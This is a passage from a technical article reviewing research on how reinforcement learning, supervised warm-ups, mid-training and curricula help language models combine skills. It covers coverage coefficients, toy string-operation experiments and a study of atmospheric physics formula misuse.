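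Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, disagree more sharply with Yuan. Their models had to write programs from 119 basic operations on colored grids. A handful of supervised examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts taught them nothing. Reinforcement learning afterwards preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper programs. Yuan's prompts spell out which functions to apply and in what order, whereas a model that writes a program has to find the sequence itself. Finding the sequence may be harder to extend, and it is closer to what a difficult mathematics problem requires.

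The number of parts only roughly measures the size of a step. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during training. The model learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and it kept having trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

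Zhang and colleagues used word problems of controlled length to compare reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty. On problems no longer than those in pre-training, reinforcement learning on any of the ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, training just beyond the pre-training range raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, while ranges that were too easy or too hard didn't give such gains. Lucky guesses can't have produced this result, because an answer counted only if every step was right. The researchers use the result to reconcile the two camps, since Yue's group tested tasks that pre-training had covered well, while Yuan's group tested a task just beyond what the model could do.

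### Coverage as a measure of the gap

Theorists describe the distance between a base model and a task by its coverage, which is roughly how much probability the model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x) over all problems x and answers y

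Here π* is the policy that training should produce. If π* writes a certain correct solution half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the ratio is 500,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs to get a high reward by chance.

For a simplified class of policies, any algorithm that can only draw samples from the model provably needs at least about C samples. The bound is lower if a strong penalty keeps π* close to the base model. A clever algorithm may need only a few reward checks even when coverage is poor, but it must still generate the samples. The bound doesn't apply to methods that receive worked solutions from outside.

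Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. This result is the theoretical counterpart of splitting a task. In the earlier example of six steps with ten options each, the coverage coefficient is a million for the whole answer but only ten for each step. If all the difficulty is in one step, that step's coefficient is still a million and splitting doesn't help.

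A single worst case can make C very large even if the model handles most of the task well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore measure the share of good answers that the model makes too rare:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π_model(y|x) ≥ N, for an answer y drawn from π

where π is a policy that gives good answers. Despite the name, a low value is better. If Cov_100 is 25%, the model makes a quarter of the good answers at least 100 times rarer than they should be. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the best of about N attempts then falls short of π by roughly this share.

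Pre-training is usually measured by how well a model predicts text on average, but this can improve while coverage gets worse, as sometimes happened during training in a graph-reasoning experiment. The model can predict better on average even as it becomes less likely to give some rare but important answers. Pre-training also can't give good coverage of a task that barely appears in its data. For most real tasks nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, so pass@k with a large k is a practical substitute.

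### Full solutions and single skills

A pass@k of zero doesn't show whether the model lacks a skill or only fails to put its skills together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore measures the two separately. (This is Anqi Qu, who is not the lead author of POPE.)

The first measurement is full-solution support, meaning whether complete correct solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest affordable k, and has some of the successful answers checked for sound reasoning. The other is coverage of primitive skills. It starts from a verified reference solution, divided into single steps. For each step, the model gets the correct intermediate result and an explicit instruction for what to do next. If q_j is its success rate on step j, the measure is

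c = the smallest q_j

The minimum matters because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. If nine steps have a 99% success rate and one has a 2% success rate, the average is 89%, but the minimum, c, is 2%.

Together, the measurements give three regimes:

- Amplification, where the model has the skills and sometimes produces full solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make those solutions frequent, with most of the gain at small k.
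- Composition-limited, where each skill works alone but full solutions are absent or very rare. Reinforcement learning can succeed if it reaches a few rewards. Otherwise the model needs a curriculum, hints, intermediate rewards or examples of combinations.
- Acquisition-limited, where at least one skill is missing or unreliable as well. The model then needs supervised data for that skill before or alongside reinforcement learning.

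A model might also produce full solutions while failing tests of the individual skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are wrong or that the model has found another method or a shortcut.

### Every skill present, and still no progress

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. F followed by G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G.

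Supervised training taught some versions of three small models only F and others both operations, and some then saw 100 or 300 worked combinations. Every version went through the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded a solution only if all of it was right. The table shows pass@1 on new combinations before and after GRPO.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
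| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models that had learned F and G carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but they solved no combination in 9,600 attempts, and the two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO. Yuan's model had also learned its functions, but it could already solve some pairs. With 100 worked examples of combinations, the Qwen models reached success rates of about 5%, which GRPO then raised to between 31% and 45%.

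Gemma is only an apparent exception, because it had rare successes that the held-out test missed. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. These successes were enough for it to start learning.

The evidence for the second measurement is weaker. After 300 combinations, the models that had never practised G alone still failed nearly every isolated test of it, although they used it correctly within some full solutions. Qu therefore says the experiments don't establish that testing single skills predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does. The results with 100 combinations hint at a benefit, though. After training on the same examples, every model that had practised G alone either succeeded for the first time or succeeded much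 more often, while the models that hadn't gained no successes. Single-skill tests may predict how much supervision a model needs, even if they don't predict whether reinforcement learning alone will work.

These are toy problems, and Qu tested only one of the suggested remedies. Even the shortest problems combined both operations, so a curriculum could not start from an easier combination.

### When the missing piece is a formula

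Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic gap in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*. They wrote atmospheric physics problems in which a familiar formula stops being valid. For a small rise in carbon dioxide, for example, the warming effect grows roughly in proportion to the concentration. For a doubling, a linear formula gives 5.35 watts per square meter, while the correct logarithmic one gives 3.71. The model isn't told which formula applies.

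Before training, the researchers sampled 1,280 answers per physical mechanism, 64 for each of 20 problems. Qwen3-8B never solved 14 of the 70 mechanisms, and it did not learn 13 of these under any version of reinforcement learning that lacked a supervised warm-up. Across Qwen3-8B and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, training succeeded on only 3 of 19 never-solved mechanisms. By contrast, Qwen3-8B learned all ten mechanisms on which more than 10% of its initial answers were right.

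Training Qwen3-8B for 200 more steps on eight mechanisms it hadn't learned didn't teach it any of them. On seven of the eight, it earned no reward in roughly 8,500 attempts at each.

Ran and colleagues then stated the correct formula in the prompt, kept the model's correct solutions, and trained the model on these examples with the formula removed from the prompt. This warm-up added 33.1 points. To make sure that the choice of mechanisms didn't explain the gain, they ran a second experiment in which they randomly assigned 0, 1, 2 or 4 examples to each of 17 difficult mechanisms. The examples raised final accuracy by 61.3 points on average.

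Most of that gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed. With one example, accuracy was 3.3% after the warm-up and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. As in Qu's experiment, rewards made success frequent once a little supervision had made it possible. A replication with another model found an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to meet the researchers' own criterion for success.

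The example worked because the model could use the formula once it had it. Qwen3-8B had never solved problems involving seven of the mechanisms, but it solved them when the prompt stated the formula. The researchers also trained it on those seven with token-by-token guidance from a frozen copy of itself that was given the formula. Accuracy rose from 0% to 70.7%, but stayed at 0% when the copy was given the wrong formula. Splitting the calculation into smaller steps would not have supplied the formula, whether the model lacked it or only had trouble recalling it.

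### Adding the missing skills first

Developers can close larger gaps with mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning that continues ordinary text prediction on data closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues gave their models worked problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied how they divided a fixed amount of compute between this stage and reinforcement learning. Giving mid-training 80% of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems of the same length, but giving reinforcement learning 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

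Zhang and colleagues found that two-operation problems were enough to prepare their models for a new type of story, so the missing training material needn't be complex. They recommend covering basic skills broadly in pre-training and using reinforcement learning to combine them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines a curriculum with a few demonstrations. The method gives each model 256 attempts per problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the model needed to reach its first success. In each of three rounds, the model imitates a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems, half of which it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and half not at all. GRPO then trains it on a range of difficulty that still contains enough problems it can solve. Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models,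 while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the demonstrations, and Yue's results suggest that demonstrations alone can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

### Telling the gaps apart before training

Splitting can let a model learn a hard task if the model already has the component skills and can solve some short combinations of them, and if each level of difficulty is close enough to the next. It can't supply a skill or fact that the model lacks. A few tests on the base model can show which case applies.

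| Target problems | Short combinations | Single steps | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solved | Any result | Any result | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Never solved | Sometimes solved | Reliable | Splitting, with small steps between levels |
| Never solved | Never solved | Reliable | A few worked combinations, then reinforcement learning |
| Never solved | Never solved | Some fail | Data or demonstrations for the missing skills first |

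The table is a guide to what to try first. For example, on the DELTA puzzles that the base model had never solved, a warm-up with partial credit was enough, and worked solutions weren't needed.

Gemma's case shows that a model can occasionally solve problems recorded as "never solved", and that the test should include the problems the model will train on. Some successes are accidental. When Ran and colleagues changed the numbers in their problems, only about half of the rare correct solutions still gave the right answer.

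If the model fails, the next test is to give it part of the solution. Qu proposes a handoff curve, which shows how often the model finishes correctly after receiving the first t steps. A sharp rise after some step suggests that the model can do the rest but struggles to get that far on its own. The rise doesn't show whether the model can't do that step or only has trouble choosing it, so the model also needs a test where the prompt states what to do and supplies the intermediate result.

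The physics study provides direct evidence that such tests can guide the choice of method. Ran and colleagues measured how well each test ranked the mechanisms that training would repair above those it wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For reinforcement learning, the base model's pass@64 scored 0.89, and its accuracy with the formula in the prompt scored 0.51. For training with guidance from the copy that saw the formula, pass@64 scored 0.62, and accuracy with the formula scored 0.86.

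Single steps are harder to test in natural problems, which often have several valid solutions with different steps. Qu's models could also fail at a skill in isolation and still use it successfully in context. Testing the short combinations directly avoids part of this difficulty, because a curriculum has to start from them anyway. Zhang and colleagues also advise repeating the measurements during training, since problems that were too hard at the start can become solvable as the model improves.
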